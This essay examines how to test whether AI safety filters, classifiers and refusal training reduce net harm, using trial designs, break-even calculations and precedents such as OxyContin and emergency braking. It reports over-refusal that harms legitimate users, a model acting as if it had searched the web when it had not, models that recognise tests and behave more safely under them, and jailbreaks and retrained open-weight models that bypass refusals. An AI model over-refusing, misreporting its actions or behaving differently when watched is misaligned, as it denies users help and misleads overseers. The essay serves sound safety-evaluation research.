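| Filters in use | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 3,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 |
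| Second only | 3,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 |
| Both | 3,250 | 4,000 | −750 |

Each filter passes when tested against no filter, but the system with both does more harm than good. Two mechanisms can also look useless when tested separately but prevent harm together. For example, a classifier that flags suspicious requests prevents nothing unless someone reads the flags, and reviewers can't act on requests they never receive.

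Fukui's third study shows why a plausible correction needs its own test. Its 180 runs tested whether telling characters to address people by name would counteract the Japanese result. When all ten characters received this instruction along with the safety instructions, the average index rose from −0.12 to +0.43 instead of falling, though the interval around that difference includes zero. Fukui never tested the naming instruction on its own, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the combination.

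Testing every combination of mechanisms soon becomes impractical, since seven mechanisms have 128 possible on-or-off combinations. Testing the complete system and then removing one mechanism at a time takes only eight tests. This measures the effect of each mechanism when all the others are on, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to drop one. But it can mislead a developer who drops several. If two filters stop the same attacks, removing either one makes little difference, so a developer might remove both and let the attacks through.

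The people who could run these tests often control only part of the system. Neumann and Singh point out that a model's developer, the company that builds an application on it, and the user may each control different parts and see little of the rest. A model developer can therefore honestly report a net benefit that disappears once a customer adds another filter.

### Excluding harmful contexts

If a mechanism does net harm in one context, the obvious remedy is to stop using it there, which could mean switching it off or withholding the whole product. For the clinic patients, either option removes the filter's loss of 3,500 units, but withholding the chatbot also takes away whatever good it does them. The clinics would therefore have reason to welcome switching off the filter and to object to losing the chatbot.

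The operator can switch the filter off for one context only if it can recognise that context when a request arrives. Switching it off for the clinics raises the total benefit from 6,500 to 10,000 units if the operator always recognises their requests. If the operator identifies the context correctly for 90% of requests in each context, the total is 8,650. This is better than using the filter everywhere as long as the operator is correct more than about 74% of the time, assuming that mistakes are no more common for attacks than for other requests.

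The assumption that attackers won't move to the unfiltered service is reasonable if patients have to log in through their clinic. It is much less reasonable if the filter is switched off for a language, because an attacker can translate a request. In the example, excluding one service would be worse than using the filter everywhere if 24 of the 100 attackers on the public chatbot moved to the unfiltered service. An operator whose filter works badly in Japanese should be cautious about switching it off for Japanese, even if the present figures favour doing so.

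Changing the mechanism is often better than removing it. The operator could block only the most suspicious requests from clinic patients, or send suspicious requests to a nurse instead of refusing them. Similarly, some airbags adjust when they sense a small passenger. Each change needs its own test in that context, because a filter with a new threshold has new error rates.

Sometimes the operator can neither recognise the context nor improve the mechanism, and so can only use it everywhere or nowhere. An operator who keeps the filter because it reduces total harm should separately report the harm it does to clinic patients, so that the clinics can decide whether to offer the chatbot at all.

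## Studies that could show a net reduction in harm

To find out whether a filter leaves clinic patients worse off, researchers have to compare the patients' outcomes with and without it. They have the most control over this comparison in a laboratory and the least when they rely on complaints from the public. More control makes it easier to show that the filter caused a difference, but the most tightly controlled tests involve no patients.

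### Laboratory comparisons

Researchers can run the same prompts through the same system twice, once with the mechanism on and once with it off. Nothing else differs, so any difference in the results that is too large to be due to chance must come from the mechanism.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) did this with several guards on small models, using both malicious and benign conversations, so it gives all four rates for the break-even formula. If 1% of conversations are malicious, a guard breaks even when one harmful conversation is as bad as the number of unnecessary refusals in the last column.

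| Guard on Llama-3.1-8B | Harm score, malicious conversations | Over-refusal, benign conversations | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% | |
| Llama-Guard-3 (reads prompts only) | 61.4% | 21.9% | 52 |
| GPT-oss-safeguard (reads prompts only) | 29.5% | 55.5% | 81 |
| TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% | 3.5 |

TrajSafe, the paper's own guard, looks far better than the others. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 146 benign conversations, in which TrajSafe would have caused four extra refusals. A rough 95% interval for the increase in refusals runs from −4 to +10 percentage points, so the break-even ratio could be as high as 13, which would still be much lower than the other guards' ratios.

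Laboratory results also depend on how long the conversations last. *SaplingGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail for teenagers' conversations on nine models, and the average share of harmful responses fell from 17.1% to 5.3%. The guardrail lowered that share by about 3 percentage points in the first reply and 18 in the third, because without it the models gave harmful responses more often as conversations went on. A test with one message per conversation would have missed most of the benefit.

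When a program plays the user, the researchers decide how that user behaves. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots, with and without a system prompt about teenage users. Without the prompt, failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 points when the teenager pushed back, and this happened with more than 80% of the chatbots. The measured value of a safeguard could therefore depend on how argumentative the simulated teenagers are.

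Experiments with real people avoid that problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people working with the model. Adding a group with a guarded model would show how much of the model's harmful help the safeguard removes. According to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Anthropic ran a similar trial in 2024 with 30 experts, three groups and two versions of Claude 3, one with safety training and one trained only to be helpful. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but with so few people it could have detected only a very large one. Because it didn't detect any help from the model, it couldn't show that safety training removed dangerous help.

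### Tests on real conversations

Developers can make laboratory tests more realistic by using conversations that people have already had. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts misbehaviour in these replies, and the resulting rate is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. A developer could test a filter similarly by generating each reply with the filter on and off. The replies generated with it off would show what refused users would have received, which ordinary logs don't contain.

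The forecasts were useful but rough. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Even a twofold error in estimating the harm from the health chatbot's filter would double or halve its break-even ratio.

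The sample also includes only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. Someone planning an attack has a reason to opt out, so a sample like this probably understates the attack share.

Anthropic has tried a different method, called a *shadow deployment*, in which a classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production classifiers this way for a month from December 2025, which produced the 0.05% refusal rate. Queries flagged by a shadow classifier still get answers unless another safeguard blocks them, so reviewers could check how many of those queries were harmless and what a refusal would have withheld. The published result covers only how often the classifiers would have acted.

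### Random assignment of users

A randomised trial assigns the mechanism to users at random. The users with and without it then differ only by chance in everything else, including things that nobody thought to measure. If the difference in harm between the groups is too large to be due to chance, the mechanism caused it. The result also includes the effects of what people do after a refusal, such as rephrasing the question or ringing a nurse.

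Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly gave real users a chatbot with or without a safeguard and then tracked the harm they suffered. Such a trial could be fairly small. It would need about 2,200 legitimate requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the half-point rise in harmful events from the health chatbot's filter. Only the requests that the filter would block need follow-up, because it has no effect on the rest.

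Suppose the filter would block 5% of legitimate requests, and that 2% of those blocked requests would end badly if the chatbot answered them and 12% if it refused. The operator could run the filter on every request and randomize only whether a block takes effect. About 100 requests that the filter would block in each group would be enough to detect the difference, so researchers would need to contact about 200 people instead of 4,400.

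*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways that randomized AI trials can still go wrong. The developer may update the model partway through, participants may ignore their instructions, or members of the control group may use AI elsewhere. In the virus-making trial, Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the control group's laptops, yet 4 of its 76 members reported occasional use of AI tools. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions. A trial of a filter should randomize accounts rather than individual requests, because a patient who gets a refusal could otherwise ask again and get an answer.

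A trial of users can't measure harm to people outside the trial, such as someone poisoned by a user. Its result also applies only to the people, model version and period it covered.

### Staged rollout

Developers often release a model or a safeguard to a few groups before everyone else. This allows a comparison between groups that already have the mechanism and groups still waiting for it. Suppose some clinics get the filter in March and their rate of harmful events rises from 1.0 to 6.5 per thousand requests. In clinics still waiting, it rises from 1.2 to 1.7 over the same weeks. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

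(6.5 − 1.0) − (1.7 − 1.2) = 5.0 per thousand

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of events that all the clinics experienced, such as a flu outbreak. The method assumes that both sets of clinics would have changed by the same amount without the filter. This is reasonable if the operator draws lots to decide which clinics get the filter first, but much less so if the first clinics volunteered because they were worried about misuse.

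The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes staged releases that begin with a small group under strict monitoring, then expand to verified customers, then researchers, and finally the public. This order helps catch problems early, but it is poor for measuring a safeguard because verified customers differ from the public in attack share and in almost every other way. The comparison also ends once everyone has the mechanism, so it misses harm that takes longer to appear.

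### Cases just above and below a threshold

Many automatic systems give each case a score and act when the score passes a threshold. Cases just above the threshold are nearly identical to cases just below it, but the system treats them differently. Comparing the two groups, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design, comes close to a randomised experiment without deliberately withholding protection from anyone.

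*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this method to study 412 million public Facebook comments posted by American adults in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. If a comment scored above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the commenter.

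The threshold didn't decide every case. Users reported some comments with lower scores, which Facebook then removed, and other systems spared some with higher scores. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of comments deleted:

Effect of deletion = (jump in outcome) / (jump in share deleted)

If later rule-breaking drops by 0.06 comments per person at the threshold, and the share of comments deleted rises by 50 percentage points, then a deletion reduces later rule-breaking by 0.12 comments per person (0.06 ÷ 0.5). This estimate applies to comments that Facebook deleted only because their score crossed the threshold.

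| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments in threads with up to 20 comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Later comments hidden or deleted in those threads | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| First offender's comments and posts over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| First offender's comments hidden or deleted over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |

Rule-breaking fell partly because people commented less. In the shorter threads, the share of later comments that broke the rules fell from about 5.4% to 3.8%, a smaller improvement than the raw counts suggest. First offenders provide better evidence of a lasting change. After 28 days they were commenting about as much as they would have without the deletion, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting fewer of their comments. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads, and neither did hiding comments.

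The study is strong evidence that deleting comments near the threshold changed users' behaviour. It is weaker evidence that deletion reduced harm, because the researchers relied on Facebook's own moderation to measure rule-breaking. Someone who learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them would appear to have stopped making threats. The researchers also didn't measure what people lost when Facebook deleted a harmless comment. Because Facebook hid comments that scored just below the deletion threshold, the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with no action.

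An AI developer could compare requests just above and just below its classifier's threshold in the same way to help decide whether to move the threshold. Suppose that 2% of requests near the threshold are attacks that would succeed, and that blocking one of the others raises the chance of a harmful event by 10 percentage points. Blocking these borderline requests reduces harm if a successful attack is more than 4.9 times as bad as the harmful event (0.98 × 0.10 / 0.02). If it is less bad than that, the threshold is too low, but the classifier may still do a lot of good by blocking requests that score far above it.

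The design also assumes that people can't control which side of the threshold their requests fall on. If attackers rephrase requests until they get through, those requests will cluster just below the threshold, and the two sides will no longer be alike. Researchers can check whether unusually many requests have scores just below the threshold.

### Before-and-after comparisons and incident reports

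A before-and-after comparison can't separate the mechanism's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Developers tend to add safeguards after a spike in misuse, and misuse would often have fallen back anyway. Ordinary variation is also large. Williams and colleagues tracked OpenAI's models over time and found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's life than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of that. A fall in harmful answers in the month after a filter's launch is therefore weak evidence that the filter worked, unless the fall is much larger than the usual swings.

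Incident reports can't show what effect a safety mechanism has. They record harmful events but not the total number of uses, and they leave out attacks that the mechanism prevented. They also miss most harm from refusals, because the person seldom knows what the model withheld. But they can reveal kinds of harm that no one thought to look for. For example, a single credible report of a robot freezing in a fire exit would show that this can happen, and researchers could then measure it in a trial.

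### How many cases a study needs

The worst outcomes are rare, so even a well-designed study may see none of them. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the "rule of three":

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

If 5,000 conversations include no serious harm, the true rate could still be 0.06%, or 600 cases in a million conversations. OpenAI's researchers set their limit for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT at about 0.003%, which is what the same calculation gives for 100,000 conversations.

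Comparing two rare rates takes far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% two-sided test, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million cases per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would raise the figure to about 4 million. Several requests from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, so the number of cases needed in practice is higher still.

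Trials that measure how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks have the same problem on a smaller scale. The virus-making trial had 153 participants in total. If AI helps novices as much as that trial's statistical model estimated, a trial would need about 2,500 people in each group to detect the increase in completed core tasks. Testing whether safeguards remove that help would take at least as many.

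For net harm, each group needs about 7.85 × (v₀ + v₁)/d² requests, where d is the net benefit per request, and v₀ and v₁ are the variances of harm per request without and with the mechanism. The health chatbot trial needs 270,000 requests per group if an attack is 200 times as bad as a harmful event, and 1.1 million if it is only 100 times as bad, because the net benefit is then closer to zero. Most of the variance comes from the attacks, because they are rare and each one is weighted so heavily.

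Researchers can reduce these numbers by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest. If a reviewer samples medical emergencies at 100 times the normal rate, each harmful event found among them counts as a hundredth of an event. This works only when researchers know where to look for harm. A problem that arises in ordinary conversations would be as hard to find as before.

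### The CAST trial

Serious outcomes are rare, but measuring something more common that seems to predict them can be badly misleading, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths.

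The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded a randomised trial to check. Patients first tried the drugs, and the main comparison included only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the treatment had already worked for all of them by the measure doctors had been using. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or switch to a placebo.

The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991, when the investigators stopped giving it because of early deaths.

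No doctor could have seen this by watching individual patients, because the extra beats disappeared and heart disease was an obvious explanation when a patient died. An operator who tracks only how often attacks succeed would likewise miss harm from refusals.

Nobody has shown a reversal like this for an AI safety mechanism, but different measures of AI risk can also give different results. In one study in the comparison of biology trials, AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer tasks. When Hong and colleagues put novices in a real laboratory, AI didn't clearly help them finish their tasks. A safeguard that removed all the help AI gave on computer tasks might therefore prevent much less harm than that result suggests.

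### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars is a more encouraging precedent, partly because researchers counted more than one kind of crash. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the system. Cars with both automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the car in front 50% less often, but other drivers ran into them from behind 20% more often.

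If a car without the system is equally likely to hit and to be hit, the system adds 20 crashes for every 50 it prevents. That net reduction of 30 is still a clear benefit, but much smaller than the headline figure. Some of the added crashes may have followed correct braking for a real hazard, but they still count as harm from the system if the driver could have avoided the hazard without stopping so hard. The comparison wasn't randomised, and people who paid extra for the system may have been more careful drivers.

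The benefit has continued in newer cars. In January 2025, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator reported that emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

The regulator investigated phantom braking in Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months, none of which reported a crash or an injury. Failure-First treats the investigation as an implicit ruling that false braking is a defect, but opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect. The complaints also can't show how often the cars braked for no reason, since many drivers presumably didn't complain.

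In April 2024 the regulator issued a rule requiring emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks from September 2029, which it estimated would save at least 360 lives a year. A carmakers' trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The rule includes two tests in which a car must not brake sharply, one over a steel plate in the road and one between two parked cars. Makers of AI filters could also require their filters to pass tests of when not to act. But passing two such tests does little to show how rare false braking is on real roads.

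### Switching protection off

Comparing a safety mechanism with no mechanism leaves some people unprotected. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give this as a reason platforms can't easily randomise moderation, since harmful comments would stay up and hostile users could exploit the lack of moderation. Even if users agree to take part in a trial, researchers can't get consent from the people an attacker would hurt.

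This objection is more serious when the trial is larger or an attack would do more harm. With the block switched off, the health chatbot would have to handle about 2,000 requests to collect 100 flagged ones from legitimate users, which would let through about 0.15 extra successful attacks on average. That risk may be acceptable if the attacks are mostly minor, but it is too high if they seek help with nerve agents. A trial large enough to measure net harm directly would need 270,000 requests without the filter and would let through about 20 extra successful attacks.

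A developer can learn something without taking that risk. It can measure attacks in a laboratory and randomise only how it treats users whose identity it has verified. It can also compare two protective designs instead of comparing one with nothing. For example, Anthropic could have randomly assigned users to its original biology classifier or the retrained one. That would have shown which was better, but not how much either improves on having no classifier.

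Refusing to run any trial also has an ethical downside. Before CAST, many people thought it was kinder to give patients the drugs than to withhold them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave more safely than it does with real users. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, and did the same for 5.4% of the real conversations. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, often made the tests recognisable.

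Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would misbehave, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned more often about how someone would oversee or grade its work, in 62% to 76% of cases in these tests and 0.12% in real use. When OpenAI based tests on real conversations, both rates came within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

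Differences in behavior between tests and real use matter most for refusal training. A separate classifier that only scores text is unlikely to treat a test differently. But if a model refuses more when a request looks like a test, laboratory tests will overstate both how many attacks the training stops and how many legitimate users it turns away. Comparing the model with and without the training doesn't remove this problem, because the training itself may cause the extra refusals during tests.

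### Who runs the test

Most of the evidence on safety mechanisms comes from the companies that built them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, acknowledges that organisational bias may give internal teams blind spots. Choices that favour the mechanism can be small and openly stated. For example, when Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they picked the weighting that gave the lowest attack success on the same data they used to report the result. Equal weighting worked almost as well for the best pair, so the choice probably mattered little, but an outsider would have set the weighting beforehand.

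Committing to predictions in advance makes this harder. OpenAI's researchers registered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4 and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though the forecasts used a method they had updated after the model's release. One hypothesis failed, and overall the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The researchers deserve credit for reporting this, and it gives readers more reason to trust their other results.

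Outsiders have much weaker methods. Failure-First recommends testing a system with and without its safety mechanism, but notes that this may be impossible for commercial products. In that case, it suggests comparing related models with different amounts of safety training, though some other difference between the models could explain the result.

Public conversations can partly substitute for private data. OpenAI's researchers repeated their method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. An outsider could use this method to check how a product behaves with its protections on, but would need the developer's help to test it with them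 off.

### A protocol for testing a mechanism

No single design covers both attacks and legitimate use, so a convincing study has to combine them. A sceptic could reasonably accept the following procedure:

1. The developer names the mechanism, the comparator, the contexts and a range of severity ratios. For the health chatbot, this could be the filter against no filter, for the public and for clinic patients, with ratios from 100 to 300.
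2. Before collecting any data, it publishes the outcomes, the sample sizes, the analysis and the rule for stopping early. The outcomes include actual harm to legitimate users as well as refusals. The versions of the model, the filter and any AI judge stay fixed until the study ends.
3. An outside team attacks the system with the mechanism on and off. It gets at least as many tries as real attackers would, and payment for each success. Graders don't know which version produced an answer.
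4. Among real users, chance decides for each account whether a block takes effect. Where a missed attack could be catastrophic, the trial compares two protective designs instead.
5. Researchers follow up both groups in the same way and ask what happened after the request. They also follow up a random sample of requests that the filter let through, in case it affects those users too.
6. An independent board sees the results as they arrive and can stop the trial, as the monitors of a drug trial can.
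7. The outside team estimates the attack share separately for each context, including from users who don't share their data if privacy rules allow. It then calculates the net benefit with a 95% interval at each severity ratio in the range.
8. The developer publishes the result whatever it is, with enough data for others to repeat the analysis.

The mechanism passes in a context only if the whole interval is above zero at every ratio in the range. If the whole interval is below zero at every ratio, the mechanism does net harm in that context. Any other result leaves the question open, and the developer has to say so. With enough data, the health chatbot's filter would pass for the public, where it breaks even if an attack is 67 times as bad as a harmful event. It would fail for clinic patients, where the break-even ratio is 667.

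## How attackers, users and developers respond to the mechanism

A safety mechanism can affect where attackers go and what operators launch. A trial that turns blocks on for some accounts and off for others holds both fixed, since attackers in both groups can switch to the same rival models and the operator has already launched the service. The trial can therefore show that a mechanism reduces harm when it actually increases harm, or the reverse.

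Suppose the operator of the hypothetical health chatbot would not have launched it without the filter. In a trial, the filter would appear to avert 75 of 80 successful attacks per million requests. But without the filter there would have been no chatbot to attack, so the filter averts no attacks and, by allowing the launch, makes up to 5 per million requests possible. The launch may still have been right, since the chatbot also helps people. Fable 5 is similar because Anthropic's alternative to using the biology classifier was to delay the release.

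### Attackers who adapt, give up or switch models

Some attackers look for a way around a filter. If a new jailbreak raises the success rate against the health chatbot's filter from 5% to 40%, the filter averts 40 attacks per million requests instead of 75, and its break-even severity ratio rises from 67 to 125. Other attackers give up, so counting blocked attempts understates the filter's benefit. If half of the 100 attackers hear about the filter and never attempt an attack anywhere, 20 of the remaining 50 succeed at the 40% rate. The filter then averts 60 attacks, although the operator's log shows only 30 blocked attempts.

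Attackers can also switch to an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor or ban people who run it on their own computers, and those users can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Failure-First tested versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other people had modified, and all of them complied at least partly with every attack, whatever the purpose of the modification. The project's grading is unreliable, since its keyword-based and AI graders agreed little more often than they would by chance, but unprotected models are clearly not hard to find.

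How much an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models trail the best closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag in general ability was about three months. The gap may have changed since, and it may be different for weapons-related biology. If the lag is three months, a closed model's safeguards delay a patient attacker by only three months, until an open-weight model can give the same level of help. By then the developer may have a stronger model, whose safeguards keep its added capability from attackers, but safeguards on last year's model may prevent very little harm. Any estimate of the harm a safeguard prevents therefore needs to include the date it applies to.

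In the net benefit formula, u allows for attackers who would have found equivalent help elsewhere. It can't fall below zero, however, so it can't describe attackers who do more harm after they switch. Let d be the share of stopped attackers who succeed elsewhere, and A′ the harm each of them then does. The harm prevented per stopped attack, which replaces uA, is:

A − dA′

At a severity ratio of 200, the health chatbot's filter prevents 15,000 units of harm and causes 5,000. If attackers do the same harm elsewhere, the filter reduces harm on balance as long as fewer than two-thirds of those it stops succeed elsewhere. If they do 50% more harm there, perhaps because nobody monitors them, the limit falls to 44%. If dA′ is larger than A, the filter increases the harm from attacks, even without counting refusals.

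### The reformulation of OxyContin

The best-measured precedent for displacement is the reformulation of the painkiller OxyContin. The pill releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but people who crushed the original version got the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped distributing that version to pharmacies and supplied only a new one that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pill whole got the same pain relief as before. The change achieved its immediate purpose, as self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

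Over the same period, heroin deaths more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states to test whether the new pill was responsible. If it was, the pill should have had the largest effect in states where the most people had misused OxyContin. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same course in states with high and low misuse before 2010, then rose faster where misuse had been high.

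Each percentage-point reduction in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied to the whole country, this effect would explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The new pill had no net effect on total overdose deaths, because changes in deaths from heroin and from other opioids largely offset each other. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third had replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had stopped abusing drugs altogether.

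Alpert suggested in an article from the American Economic Association that the new pill might do good later if fewer people started misusing opioids. Powell and Pacula (2021) looked for this benefit in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, but found that the change increased overdose deaths. By 2017, a state with one standard deviation more exposure to the change had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people as a result. More people were also entering treatment for heroin for the first time. Powell and Pacula think the new customers enlarged the illegal market and sellers then began mixing in fentanyl, a cheap and very potent opioid. Deaths from cocaine mixed with synthetic opioids also rose, so the harm may have spread well beyond people who had misused OxyContin.

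How much the new OxyContin contributed to the shift towards illegal opioids is still in dispute. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that most opioid pills shipped to West Virginia were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone. Total shipments peaked in the third quarter of 2011, and the shift towards illegal opioids in overdose deaths fitted that date better than the release of the new OxyContin. The difference in fit was modest, the data came from one state, and the researchers picked the date of the peak from the shipment data. Their explanation also involves displacement, since they suggest that a wider fall in supply pushed people towards heroin.

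The supply of illegal drugs was also growing. *Trends in Deaths Involving Heroin and Synthetic Opioids Excluding Methadone* (O'Donnell, Gladden and Seth, 2017) names sharp increases in heroin and illegally made fentanyl as a likely contributor to the deaths. The growing supply could have raised deaths even if OxyContin hadn't changed, but it doesn't explain why heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been highest.

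An AI filter may not have the same effect. Many people who misused OxyContin were dependent on opioids, so they had a strong reason to find a substitute. Someone with a passing idea of poisoning a neighbour may drop it after a refusal. Heroin was also more dangerous than the pills it replaced, while an open-weight model is usually less capable than the model that refused. An attacker who switches will often do less harm, though nobody may notice the attempt. But anyone who had measured only the misuse of OxyContin would have called the new pill a success, and a developer that counts only attacks on its own model could make the same mistake.

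### Legitimate users who go elsewhere

Refused users with legitimate requests can switch too. Nobody seems to have measured how many do so after an AI model refuses them, but there is evidence from laws that make pornography sites check visitors' ages. David Lang and colleagues found in 2025 that in American states with such laws, searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by about half, and those for software that hides a user's location rose by about a quarter. Many people evidently looked for a way round the check instead of giving up, though searches don't measure actual visits, and some of these users may have been the minors whom the laws were meant to keep out.

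A refusal can be more or less harmful depending on where the user goes next. A security team that gets good help from an unrestricted model loses only a little time, but a teenager in distress may end up using a companion app with no safeguards. Researchers who follow up with refused users therefore need to ask where they went and what happened there.

Users leaving can also distort the operator's figures. Suppose the health chatbot's filter refuses 5% of legitimate requests, and people then start taking 40% of the legitimate questions it would refuse to another service. Of every 100 legitimate requests, 98 remain and the filter refuses 3, so the false refusal rate falls to 3.1%. The filter appears to have improved, but it makes the same errors as before, and some of the people it harmed have gone elsewhere because of them.

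### Users who take more risk

People who feel protected may be less careful. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that this had happened with cars. Engineering studies implied that American highway deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices, but Peltzman concluded that drivers' behaviour had cancelled virtually all of this benefit. His data over time suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were dying, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

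Later studies mostly found a weaker effect, or none. In a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat-belt use across American states and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the road-safety regulator had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. Anti-lock brakes are a better example of Peltzman's effect. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with these brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them, and their drivers drove less carefully. One plausible reason is that drivers notice the improved braking and use it to go faster, whereas a seat belt doesn't change how the car handles.

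If the same is true of AI, people will compensate most when they notice the protection and gain something by relying on it. Suppose a programmer reviews every action of an AI agent and catches 90% of the harmful ones, so 10 of every 100 harmful actions get through. The programmer then installs a guard that stops 80% of harmful actions, and stops reviewing. Now 20 get through. If the programmer instead keeps reviewing the remaining actions but catches only 45% of the harmful ones, 11 get through, one more than before the guard was installed. A laboratory test of the guard would show an 80% reduction in both cases, because the programmer isn't part of the test.

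### Developers who do less or release more

Companies that deploy AI may also trust a mechanism too much. In Failure-First's tests, a system prompt that warned models about attacks lowered the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 6.7%. But an attack method called semantic inversion still succeeded in 33% to 67% of attempts, whatever the defence. On one model, Nemotron 30B, 80% of attacks succeeded with or without two simpler safety prompts. A company that read only the average could rely on a prompt that does nothing for its own model.

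Developers should report results for each model and type of attack. Failure-First also argues that safety measures are creating a false sense of security. The tests show how that could happen, but they don't measure what any company believed or did as a result.

The project's claim that certifying robots could do net harm has the same weakness, because it assumes that companies with a certificate will add less physical protection. Whether the lost protection outweighs the benefits of testing depends on how many companies do this. Suppose half of companies would install physical protection without certification, and it prevents 80% of the harm at each company that installs it. Average harm is then 60% of its unprotected level. If the testing needed for a certificate removes 10% of the remaining harm, certification does net harm when more than about 8 in every 100 companies skip physical protection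 because of it. If testing removes 40%, certification can't do net harm, because more than 50 in every 100 companies would have to skip the protection and only 50 would have installed it.

Nobody has measured either number, so the claim is a hypothesis. It also assumes that the certificate doesn't require physical protection. If it did, certification could lead more companies to install that protection.

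A developer can cancel a safeguard's benefit even when it judges the risks correctly. Suppose a developer will accept an expected 0.2 extra successful attacks a year from its model, and a better safeguard lowers the figure to 0.1. The developer can then release a more capable model that brings the figure back to 0.2. Users get a better model, but the expected harm from attacks is the same as before. There is little systematic evidence on how often developers do this.

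### The postponed-failure argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could increase expected harm by letting AI become more powerful before it fails. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so it would be wrong to give her any. The argument about AI has four premises:

- **Certain failure:** a safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
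- **Getting worse:** the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- **Comparison:** with safety measures, AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
- **Common decency:** people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

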